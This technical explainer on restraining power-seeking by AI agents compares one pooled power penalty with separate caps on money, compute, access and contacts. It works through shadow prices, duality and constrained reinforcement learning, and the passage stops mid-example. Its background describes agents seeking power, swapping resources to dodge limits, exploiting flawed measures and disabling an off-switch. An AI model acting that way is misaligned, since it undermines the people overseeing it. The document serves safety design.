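# One power penalty or separate resource caps for AI agents

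## What is the difference between one power score and separate limits?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, and they write code, use other software, make purchases and send messages to people. Along the way, an agent can gain resources that it keeps after the step it needed them for, such as money in an account, a password or a person who answers its emails. A designer can restrain this growth in two ways. One is to combine everything the agent gains into a single number, an aggregate power score, and subtract a penalty for it from the agent's reward. The other is to set a separate limit on each resource, which doesn't rise when the agent holds less of another.

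### The four resources

Four kinds of gain matter here. Money is the funds an agent can spend. Compute is processor time, which lets an agent run longer calculations or more copies of itself. Access covers accounts, passwords and permissions in computer systems. Contacts are the people an agent can reach who may act on what it writes. An agent's resource vector, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$, lists how much of each it uses or holds.

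More power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that this is close to true by definition, since power is what makes objectives easier to reach. His examples of power-seeking by an AI system include acquiring money or extra computing resources, hacking, gaining unauthorised channels of influence and causing people to do things for it. He also points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the agents learned strategies that depended on controlling boxes and ramps. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that the incentive to seek power comes from generality, since developers have strong reasons to build agents that can handle many goals, and power helps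 with many goals.

None of this makes power-seeking inevitable. Carlsmith calls the link an empirical claim and allows that training might produce agents that never consider such plans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say it depends on the system and the constraints under which it operates. It also depends on how much effort gaining power takes. As Carlsmith observes, most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A penalty makes acquiring power less worthwhile, while a limit rules out some acquisitions whatever they would be worth.

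### Why power is not a count of resources

Both designs measure resources, but the designer cares about power, and the two can differ. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by drawing many possible goals at random and averaging how well the agent could do on each from its present position. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. A third outcome raises the figure only to 3/4, so equal additions to the agent's options add unequal amounts of power. The measure also depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal is to be shut down,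 the shut-down state has the most power.

Kinds of power also differ in how well they convert into one another. Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”*, separates dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what one wants. Bargaining power is fungible. With enough traders and goods, each participant's position reduces roughly to one budget, which money can measure. He also treats dominance as one-dimensional, a ranking of who backs down to whom. The ability to get what one wants has no single scale. His example is Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who in 1774 protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France had far more wealth and authority but could not turn either into a cure, and he died of smallpox that same year. Wentworth suggests, however, that skill at poorly understood problems might be a single general measure of this ability.

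The four resources don't fit a common scale equally well. Money fits by definition, and compute comes close because firms rent it by the hour, but access and contacts fit badly. An administrator's password to a hospital's records, for example, has no legitimate market price, and it lets an agent do things it couldn't pay for with an ordinary budget. Any weight a designer gives that password in a power score is a judgement about which goals the agent might pursue with it.

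### The two designs as formulas

The formulas below use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states of the environment, the available actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. $R(\pi)$ is the total task reward a policy earns on average, and $x_i(\pi)$ is the amount of resource $i$ it uses or holds.

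The scalar penalty gives the agent this problem:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) - c \sum_i w_i\, x_i(\pi)$$

The weights $w_i$ turn four different units into points of power, and the coefficient $c$ sets how much task reward the agent loses per point. The weights also fix an exchange rate between every pair of resources. If a system password has five times the weight of a thousand dollars, the agent can take one more password, give up five thousand dollars, and receive the same penalty.

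Separate caps give it a different problem:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Separate caps specify no exchange rate, although each cap that actually restrains the agent implies a shadow price for its resource. When each $x_i$ is a total that builds up over time, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which adds cost functions and limits to the ordinary model. The goal is then to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted costs stay below the limits.

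A standard constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) caps expected spending, so an agent that spends nothing in nine runs and 100,000 dollars in the tenth satisfies an average cap of 10,000 dollars per run. If safety depends on the cap holding in every run, the designer needs something stronger, such as a check that stops the run.

The designer also has to choose a different kind of number for each formula. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) trains agents both ways on one problem, with weights on ethical violations from 0.1 to 10 and budgets from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode. A designer can interpret a budget of two violations without knowing the size of the task reward, but needs to know it to interpret a weight of 3.

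### Two choices, four combinations

The scalar penalty differs from separate caps in two ways. It is soft, meaning the agent can exceed a given level by accepting a larger penalty, whereas caps are hard limits. It is also pooled, meaning it applies to a total rather than to each resource. These two choices are independent, so there are four possible designs.

- A **scalar penalty** is soft and pooled. Attainable utility preservation, described below, is the best-known precedent.
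- An **aggregate limit** is hard and pooled. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses constraints of this form, which hold a weighted sum of allocations under one bound.
- **Separate penalties** are soft and separate. The penalty functions that *CSPO* (2026) describes are zero up to a limit and can charge for any excess; a designer can attach one to each resource.
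- **Separate caps** are hard and separate, as when Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give an agent its own budget for each resource.

Separate penalties need that threshold, or at least some other nonlinearity, to differ from a scalar penalty. If the designer penalizes each resource at a constant rate per unit, the four penalties add up to a weighted sum, which is itself a scalar penalty.

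A small example with invented numbers pulls the two choices apart. Let the score count 1 point for each 1,000 dollars, 2 for each 100 processor-hours, 5 for each computer system the agent can administer and 1 for every ten people it can reach. The agent has three plans:

- Plan A takes 10,000 dollars, 200 processor-hours, one system and ten people. That makes 20 points, and the plan is worth 50 to the task.
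- Plan B takes four systems and nothing else. It also scores 20 points, and is worth 60.
- Plan C is plan A with another 15,000 dollars. It scores 35 points and is worth 78.

Suppose the aggregate limit $L$ is 20 points and the separate caps $b_i$ equal the amounts in plan A. The separate penalties use the same weights as the score but apply only to amounts above those caps.

| Design | The agent maximises | Plan chosen if $c = 1$ | Plan chosen if $c = 2$ |
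|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar penalty | $R - c\sum_i w_i x_i$ | C | B |
| Separate penalties | $R - c\sum_i w_i \max(0,\, x_i - b_i)$ | C | A |
| Aggregate limit | $R$, subject to $\sum_i w_i x_i \le L$ | B | B |
| Separate caps | $R$, subject to $x_i \le b_i$ for every $i$ | A | A |

At the lower charge, both soft designs let the agent accept the charge and pick plan C. When the charge is doubled, the agent picks the same plan under each soft design as under its hard counterpart. *CSPO* notes, however, that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match a hard constraint exactly only as the coefficient grows without bound, while certain penalties with a kink can do so at a finite value.

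The gap between plan A and plan B remains under the higher charge. The agent ends up administering four systems under either pooled design but only one under either separate design, because pooling allows it to offset more access by using less money, compute and contacts. The dispute between one power score and separate limits is mainly about this second choice, whether to pool the resources or limit each separately.

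Whether to use soft penalties or hard constraints is a separate dispute. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues for constraints. Fixed penalties are still used, partly because they are easy to build. For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) sets its penalty coefficient in advance and leaves an adjustable coefficient and a hard constraint to future work.

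### Attainable utility preservation

The scalar design has a precedent from 2019. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for agents whose designers may have specified the reward wrongly. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which can be random. Before each action $a$ in state $s$ the agent estimates how well it could do on each auxiliary goal if it took the action, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, and how well if it did nothing for one step, $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

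$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty comparable across environments, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $c$. A change in any auxiliary goal adds to the same total, so the method pools the changes into one penalty.

AUP uses absolute values, so it penalises losses of ability as well as gains. It has to count gains because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss this. *Appendix: No free impact* summarises a conceptual version that drops the auxiliary goals and penalises the agent for changes in its power in the intuitive sense. If only increases count, the agent's objective is its task score minus a constant times the power it gains. This is the scalar penalty with a true measure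 of power in place of the weighted sum.

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, but with the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished the task. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test because the penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step. An agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step, so this comparison showed almost no gain from disabling it now. The penalty came to 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor in the experiments. They suggested comparing outcomes several steps ahead instead. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding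 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the tests to environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules on a grid produce complex patterns. All of this is earlier work on toy problems, and it gives little direct evidence about agents that hold budgets and passwords.

*Conservative Agency* also gives a reason for not using constraints, which is that a designer may be unable to specify all the relevant ones in advance. This is a fair argument for AUP, which needs no list of what to protect, but not for a weighted sum of money, compute, access and contacts. The designer of that sum has to list the same four resources as the designer of separate caps, and also has to choose weights for them. Separate limits have a precedent in the principle of least privilege, which says that an agent should have only the permissions and power its task requires.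 Hendrycks and Mazeika list this among the standard design principles of safety-critical systems.

### Three tests

Three tests help in choosing between a pooled power score and separate limits. The first is substitution, in which an agent replaces a limited or expensive resource with another that achieves the same end, as in Plan B. A design does well on this test if pressure on one resource does not simply shift the agent's growth to another.

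The second is Goodhart pressure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises against it. A power score can carry a wrong weight, a meter can misread, and some sources of power appear in neither the score nor the list of caps. An agent that searches hard for high reward will tend to find and exploit such errors, so the test for each design is how much extra power a given error lets the agent gain.

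The last test is whether the rule permits trade-offs that the designer would have refused if asked. A designer who counts one system password as 5,000 dollars in a single power score allows every swap at that rate, including one that gives the agent its fourth password.

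## How does a cap put a price on a resource?

A designer can cap an agent's compute at 40 hours without stating what an hour is worth. But if the cap keeps the agent from doing useful work, one more hour would add a definite amount to the value of the task, and that amount is the cap's shadow price. A penalty would charge the agent that same price for every hour it uses. Lagrangian duality, the theory that connects limits with prices, gives the exact relation between caps and penalties.

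### Two jobs under four caps

Suppose an agent can do two kinds of job. An analysis job needs a lot of computation, and an outreach job consists mostly of writing to people. The numbers in this example are invented. A GPU-hour is an hour on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and a credential is a password or access key.

| | Value | Money | Compute | Access | Contacts |
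|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis job | 8 | $10 | 4 GPU-hours | 1 credential | 0 |
| Outreach job | 5 | $20 | 1 GPU-hour | 1 credential | 3 |
| Cap | | $300 | 40 GPU-hours | 20 credentials | 24 |

If the agent does $u$ analysis jobs and $v$ outreach jobs, its problem is

$$\max_{u,v \ge 0}\; 8u + 5v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{aligned} 10u + 20v &\le 300 \\ 4u + v &\le 40 \\ u + v &\le 20 \\ 3v &\le 24 \end{aligned}$$

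Fractions of a job are allowed, which makes sense if the numbers are averages over many runs.

The cap on contacts allows at most 8 outreach jobs. Those take 8 GPU-hours and leave 32, enough for 8 analysis jobs. Dropping an outreach job to make room for more analysis lowers the total value, because it frees one GPU-hour, enough for only a quarter of an analysis job, and so loses 5 points and gains 2. The best plan is 8 jobs of each kind, worth $64 + 40 = 104$. It uses all 40 GPU-hours and all 24 contacts, but only 240 dollars and 16 credentials, so the caps on compute and contacts are binding and the other two are slack.

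Raising the compute cap from 40 to 44 allows a ninth analysis job, which adds 8 to the total, or 2 per GPU-hour. Raising the contacts cap from 24 to 27 allows a ninth outreach job, which adds 5 but takes a GPU-hour away from analysis, and that lowers the total by 2. The net gain is 3 for three contacts, or 1 each. More money or more credentials would add nothing. The shadow prices are therefore 2 for compute, 1 for contacts and 0 for money and access.

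If we multiply each price by its cap and add the results, we get $2 \cdot 40 + 1 \cdot 24 = 104$, which matches the value of the best plan, and not by coincidence.

### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian turns each limit into a charge. It takes the task reward, subtracts a price $\lambda_i$ for every unit of resource $i$ above the cap, and adds the same price for every unit left unused:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big( x_i(\pi) - b_i \big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

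Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \Big[ R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i(\pi) \Big] + \sum_i \lambda_i b_i$$

Once the prices are fixed, the agent's actions don't affect the last sum, so maximising the Lagrangian is the same as maximising the reward minus a weighted sum of resources. This is the scalar penalty, with $c\,w_i = \lambda_i$. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that choosing such coefficients amounts to designing a single reward for several requirements at once, which they consider about as hard as the original problem.

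Prices also give a bound on what any plan can achieve under the caps. For a policy that respects every cap, $x_i - b_i$ is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Let $P^\star$ be the best reward under the caps and let $d(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, including those that break the caps. Then $d(\lambda) \ge P^\star$ for every list of non-negative prices. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this bound as low as possible:

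$$D^\star = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda)$$

The duality gap is $D^\star - P^\star$. When it is zero, some list of prices gives exactly the value that the caps allow.

For the two jobs, numbering the resources in the order of the table, the Lagrangian is

$$\begin{aligned} &(8 - 10\lambda_1 - 4\lambda_2 - \lambda_3)\,u + (5 - 20\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 - \lambda_3 - 3\lambda_4)\,v \\ &\quad + 300\lambda_1 + 40\lambda_2 + 20\lambda_3 + 24\lambda_4 \end{aligned}$$

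Each bracket is a job's value after charges. If either is positive, the agent could repeat that job without end and the bound would be infinite, so the charges for each job must add up to at least the job's value. Charging 8 per credential and nothing for the other resources meets this condition and gives a bound of $8 \cdot 20 = 160$. Charging 5 per GPU-hour also meets it, with a bound of 200. Prices of 2 for compute and 1 for contacts lower the bound to 104. Since a plan worth 104 exists, this bound proves that no plan is worth more, and no prices can lower the bound further.

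### What has to hold at the optimum

Four conditions identify an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ and its prices $\lambda^\star$. Mathematicians call them the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT for short.

1. The policy respects every cap: $x_i(\pi^\star) \le b_i$.
2. No price is negative: $\lambda_i^\star \ge 0$.
3. A slack cap has a price of zero: $\lambda_i^\star \big( b_i - x_i(\pi^\star) \big) = 0$.
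4. At these prices, $\pi^\star$ maximises the Lagrangian.

Prices can't be negative. Raising a cap can't make the agent's best plan worse, because the agent can leave the extra amount unused. A negative price would also reward the agent for using more of a resource that the designer wants to limit.

The third condition covers money and credentials in the example. The agent leaves 60 dollars and four credentials unused, so a higher cap on either is worth nothing. Only a binding cap can have a positive price, but even a binding cap can have a price of zero. If the credentials cap had been 16, the agent would have been exactly at it, and a seventeenth credential would still have added nothing.

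At the right prices, neither job is worth more than the resources it takes. An analysis job earns $8 - 2 \cdot 4 = 0$ after charges and an outreach job earns $5 - 2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 3 = 0$. Both break even at any quantity, so these prices alone don't make the agent stop at 8. *ZEBRA* (2026), a method for dividing one budget among the phases of a multi-agent system, uses a familiar economic form of the same condition. It allocates the budget so that one more unit would add the same value in every active phase, except those that have reached their own maximum. That shared marginal value is the shadow price.

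The conditions carry over to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). *LOLLA* (2026), which trains a controller for radio links, states the second and third of them for its own CMDP. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, give the interpretation as a derivative:

$$\frac{\partial P^\star}{\partial b_i} = \lambda_i^\star$$

In the system, three cooperating agents search a network of facts to answer questions. The system has separate budgets for changes to the working network, steps taken and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The price of steps is the accuracy the system would gain from one more step on average, and the price of tokens is the gain from one more token.

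A derivative is a local rate, so the 2 points per GPU-hour apply only near the example's compute cap. The table changes the compute cap and holds the other three caps fixed.

| Compute cap (GPU-hours) | Price per GPU-hour | Price per contact | Price per credential | Price per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 56 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 56 to 80 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 80 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

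With very little compute, the agent uses all of it for outreach, which yields 5 per GPU-hour, compared with 2 for analysis. Once outreach has used up the contacts, extra compute goes to analysis. At 56 GPU-hours, the agent is doing 12 analysis jobs and 8 outreach jobs and has run out of credentials. It can then add an analysis job only by dropping an outreach job, and each swap takes three more GPU-hours and gains 3. The shadow price of a credential jumps from 0 to 4, although the credentials cap hasn't changed. A shadow price depends on all the caps, so a designer can't work it out from one resource alone.

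### One coefficient against four prices

The designer of a scalar penalty fixes the weights in advance and can then adjust only $c$, which raises or lowers all the charges in proportion. With four caps, each cap produces its own price, and the ratios between the prices can change.

Suppose a designer happens to choose weights of 2 per GPU-hour, 1 per contact and 0 for every other resource. With $c = 1$, these weights match the shadow prices in the example. If both jobs become twice as valuable, the shadow prices double to 4 and 2, and the designer can match them again by doubling $c$.

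Suppose instead that only outreach becomes more valuable, rising from 5 to 8. Under the caps, the best plan is still 8 jobs of each kind, now worth 128. The price of compute stays at 2, since an analysis job is still worth 8 and still takes four GPU-hours. The price of a contact rises to 2, because the resources used by an outreach job must now be worth 8 in total, so $2 + 3\lambda_4 = 8$. At these prices, the capped resources are again worth as much as the plan: $2 \cdot 40 + 2 \cdot 24 = 128$. A GPU-hour was worth two contacts and is now worth one, although the designer did not change the caps.

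No value of $c$ can make that change. With $c = 1$, analysis breaks even but each outreach job earns a surplus of 3, so the agent takes on as many outreach jobs as it can find, with no limit on how many people it contacts. With $c = 1.6$, outreach breaks even but each analysis job loses 4.8, so the agent stops doing analysis. To match the caps, the designer would have to notice that the task had changed and adjust the weights themselves.

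The aggregate limit is the hard-constraint version of the scalar penalty. Because it is a single constraint, it has a single multiplier, which plays the same role as $c$. Separate caps correspond to a penalty whose weights the designer does not set.

The weight in a power score is meant to measure how much power a resource gives the agent, while a shadow price measures how useful the resource is to the task. In the example, a credential has a shadow price of zero, and the price would still be zero if the credential opened a hospital's patient records. The capped design accounts for the danger of a credential only through the level of the cap, 20. If a designer adds a danger penalty of 1 per credential to the prices of 2 and 1, each job loses 1 point, so the agent does neither, even though four credentials were unused. Weights that reflect danger will therefore generally not reproduce what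 the caps do.

Fixed coefficients are also awkward to set. *Position* describes a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero. Tuning a penalty coefficient by repeated bisection took seven complete training runs to get close to that target. Even then, a coefficient tuned for one task rarely works for another, whereas a 50% limit means the same thing for every task.

### How a learning agent finds the prices

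A designer who enforces caps with a check that stops the run never needs to know the prices. They matter when the agent has to learn to work within the caps, because they turn the problem into one that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The usual approach is a primal-dual method, which alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current prices, treating them as a penalty. Then it compares actual use with each cap and corrects the price:

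$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big( 0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\, ( x_i(\pi) - b_i ) \big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. A resource's price rises while the agent exceeds the cap, falls while the agent is under it, and never goes below zero.

Suppose that partway through training the prices are 1.5 per GPU-hour, 1.2 per contact, and 0 for money and credentials, and that $\eta = 0.05$. The current policy does 10 analysis jobs and 6 outreach jobs.

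- It uses 46 GPU-hours, 6 over the cap, so the price of compute rises to $1.5 + 0.05 \cdot 6 = 1.8$.
- It uses 18 contacts, 6 under the cap, so their price falls to $1.2 - 0.05 \cdot 6 = 0.9$.
- It uses 220 dollars and 16 credentials. Both caps are slack and both prices stay at zero.

Before the step, an analysis job earned 2 after charges and an outreach job lost 0.1. Now an analysis job earns 0.8 and an outreach job earns 0.5. The agent has less reason to add analysis and, for the first time, some reason to add outreach. Both changes move it toward 8 jobs of each kind.

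A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$, as *Position* observes, in which the prices never leave their starting values.

With a single budget, the price can be found more quickly. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed number of tokens among many questions for a language model. Its method guesses a price, works out how many tokens each question would justify at that price and adds them up. It then raises the price if the total is over budget or lowers it if there is a surplus, halving the range of possible prices each time. This works because total use falls steadily as the price rises. According to *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), every question gets the maximum at a price of zero, and the easiest questions lose compute first as the price rises, because they gain least from it. With several resources,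 searching for one price at a time isn't enough, because the price of compute also changes how many contacts the agent makes.

Zhao and colleagues apply the update separately to each of their three budgets. They criticise single-penalty methods for mixing different resources together, which makes each one hard to control. On a set of questions about films, the full system answered 87.3% correctly. A version with fixed prices answered 84.6% correctly, with 6% more delay and 15% more growth in the working network. This comparison supports adjustable prices over fixed ones, but it doesn't show how much having three separate prices helps. In a separate test with tight budgets, the system's feasibility rate was 0.34, against 0.117 for a version without prices, so it still failed to meet the budgets most of the time. When the budgets have to hold, operators can run the trained system in a mode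 that stops it when a budget runs out.

Learned prices don't always beat a well-chosen fixed penalty. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to complete tasks within budgets for tokens, calls to other software or steps. They compared eleven training objectives, some of which learn a separate price for overspending at each budget level, because a single constraint across all levels would let an agent break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. One objective combined a learned price for how often the agent overspent with a fixed penalty for how much. On average, it came closest to the best method at each budget. But the agents generally stayed within budget most reliably under a fixed rule that gave a reward of −1 for any overspending, whether or not they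 finished the task. Each agent had only one kind of budget, so the experiment doesn't test how several prices interact.

Another weakness of primal-dual methods is that prices and policy can oscillate. When the price of compute is high, the agent uses too little, so the price falls. The agent then uses too much, and the price rises again. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this oscillation in a problem with just two actions. Older guarantees typically apply to a mixture, in which the designer stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each deployment. The mixture meets the limits on average, but any single policy in it may violate them badly.

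Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy instead. Their method rewards the policy for some randomness and pulls the prices gently towards zero, which damps the swings. The number of policy updates it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many. Solving the agent's problem almost completely before every price change lowers the growth to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times the work, but each price change then requires an inner training loop. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep updating the prices after training. The agent observes the current prices along with its surroundings and changes its behaviour as the prices change. They prove that its long-run averages then satisfy every constraint, provided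 that some policy can satisfy them all with some margin, rewards are bounded and the measured averages are unbiased.

### When prices and caps give the same value

For the two jobs, the best bound from prices equalled the value of the best plan under the caps. The two are always equal in linear problems with a finite optimum, but reinforcement learning isn't linear in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap between them. Paternain and colleagues proved that CMDPs are an exception, with zero duality gap ($P^\star = D^\star$) if the conditions below hold.

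- The reward and the resource use at each step are bounded.
- Some policy stays strictly below every cap. This is Slater's condition, and for an agent that could simply do nothing it usually holds.
- The designer considers all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

The theorem covers expected totals in which later steps count for less.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected resource use are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its expected reward and resource use are also averages of theirs. If the first two are the best policies for two sets of caps, the third fits within the average of the caps and earns the average of the rewards. The best value at the average caps is therefore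 at least the average of the two best values. This makes the best value a concave function of the caps, so more of a resource never brings increasing returns. The prices in the table of compute caps follow this pattern, falling from 5 to 2 to 1 to 0.

Concavity closes the gap because a straight line, or a flat surface when there are several caps, can touch a concave curve at one point and stay above it everywhere else. The shadow prices are the slopes of the line or surface that touches the curve at the designer's caps. Slater's condition keeps these slopes finite. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) shows, in a related setting, that the room a safe policy leaves below the cap limits how large the price can be.

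The gap between the best result under a cap and the best bound from prices can depend on whether the agent may choose at random. Suppose an agent can run one indivisible project that is worth 10 and takes 10 GPU-hours, under a cap of 5. If it must make the same choice every time, it can't run the project and gets a value of 0, while the best bound from prices is 5. If it may run the project with probability one half, it gets an average value of 5 and uses 5 GPU-hours on average, so the gap disappears. But half of its runs use twice the cap, so a designer who needs every run to stay under the cap can't rely on the theorem. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) partly addresses this by applying the theorem to constraints that give more weight to bad outcomes, after showing that they fit the same form once certain thresholds are fixed.

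For an agent that runs indefinitely, an average per step can be more natural than a discounted total. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that the gap is also zero with averages, for finite problems in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, apart from states it leaves for good. The proof requires only that some policy satisfies the constraints, even if no policy stays strictly within them.

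Real agents use neural networks, which can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is then at most

$$\Big( B_0 + B \sum_i \lambda_i \Big) \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, $B_0$ and $B$ are the bounds on reward and resource use per step, and the $\lambda_i$ are the prices under slightly tighter caps. The loss shrinks as the network improves, but high prices and long horizons magnify it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last fraction is $100\,\epsilon$. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved the agent's problem exactly at each price, and it grew as they made the policy coarser. With the coarsest policies the agent couldn't learn the task. They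 also concede that many networks in practice output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, which falls short of what the result assumes.

Paternain and colleagues conclude from the theorem that caps and penalty coefficients trace the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which the agent can't gain more reward without using more of some resource. For any caps that satisfy the theorem's conditions, some list of prices gives the same optimal value. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on the same mathematics, calls these prices "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. It adds that an agent maximising the merged reward may still break the caps.

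However, the equivalence requires a free coefficient for every resource. A power score with fixed weights reaches only the points on the front where the shadow prices are in the same proportion as the weights. To choose matching weights, a designer first has to find the shadow prices, which means solving the problem with the caps.

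## When can no fixed set of weights reproduce the caps?

Even if a designer solves the capped optimization problem and uses the exact shadow prices as penalty weights, the agent may behave differently from one under the caps. In some tasks, those weights leave it indifferent between the right plan and many wrong ones. In others, no weights make the right plan optimal.

### Indifference at the correct prices

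The analysis and outreach jobs from the earlier example have this problem. Both break even at the shadow prices of 2 per GPU-hour and 1 per contact, so the agent's total after charges is zero whether it does no jobs, 8 of each kind or 1,000 of each kind. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the plan that the caps select over the others.

No weight on compute makes the agent stop at 40 GPU-hours. At a weight of 1.9, the value of each analysis job exceeds its penalty by 0.4 and that of each outreach job by 0.1, so the agent takes on as many of both as it can find. At 2.1, every job's penalty exceeds its value, so the agent does nothing.

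Fixed weights fail here because the hundredth analysis job is worth exactly as much as the first. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that after $u$ analysis jobs a little more analysis is worth $16 - u$ per job, and after $v$ outreach jobs a little more outreach is worth $13 - v$. At 8 jobs of each kind these values are still 8 and 5, so the best plan under the caps stays the same, and so do the shadow prices. But an agent penalized at those prices now has a reason to stop at 8 analysis jobs, because any more analysis is worth less than its penalty of 8 per job.

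| Price per GPU-hour | Jobs with constant returns | Jobs with diminishing returns | GPU-hours with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | No limit | 8.4 analysis, 8.1 outreach | 41.7 |
| 2.0 | Any number | 8 analysis, 8 outreach | 40 |
| 2.1 | None | 7.6 analysis, 7.9 outreach | 38.3 |

*Position* proves the general version for convex problems, in which returns never increase. For these problems, the correct coefficients make the capped solution optimal under the penalty, and it is the only optimum if returns strictly diminish. An error in a coefficient matters more when returns diminish slowly. If the values in the example fell a tenth as fast, the same 0.1 error would put the agent 17 GPU-hours over the cap instead of 1.7.

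The same paper reports such a jump in a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next one tried, 2.15, gave 75%, although a finer search might have found a value in between.

### Dents in the trade-off curve

Weights fail more completely when returns increase. *Position* adapts an example from Degrave and Korshunova:

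$$\min_{x \in [0,\, \pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon$$

We can read $\cos x$ as the share of a task left undone and $\sin x$ as the amount of a resource the agent uses. As $x$ increases, the agent completes more of the task and uses more of the resource, so its best choice under a cap of $\epsilon$ is the $x$ where $\sin x = \epsilon$. With a cap of 0.6, the agent uses 0.6 units and leaves 0.8 of the task undone.

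With a penalty of coefficient $c$, the agent instead minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$. The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative between the two ends of the interval, so the minimum is always at an end. The total is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the agent goes to $\pi/2$ and uses a full unit, well over the cap. If $c$ is above 1, it uses nothing. If $c$ is exactly 1, the two ends tie, so no coefficient leads the agent to use 0.6.

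Knowing the multiplier doesn't help either. At the capped solution, the slope of the trade-off between task and resource is $\epsilon / \sqrt{1 - \epsilon^2}$, or 0.75 for a cap of 0.6. If we set $c$ to this slope, the usual choice from calculus, the total at the capped solution is $0.8 + 0.75 \cdot 0.6 = 1.25$, which is the highest, and therefore worst, value on the interval.

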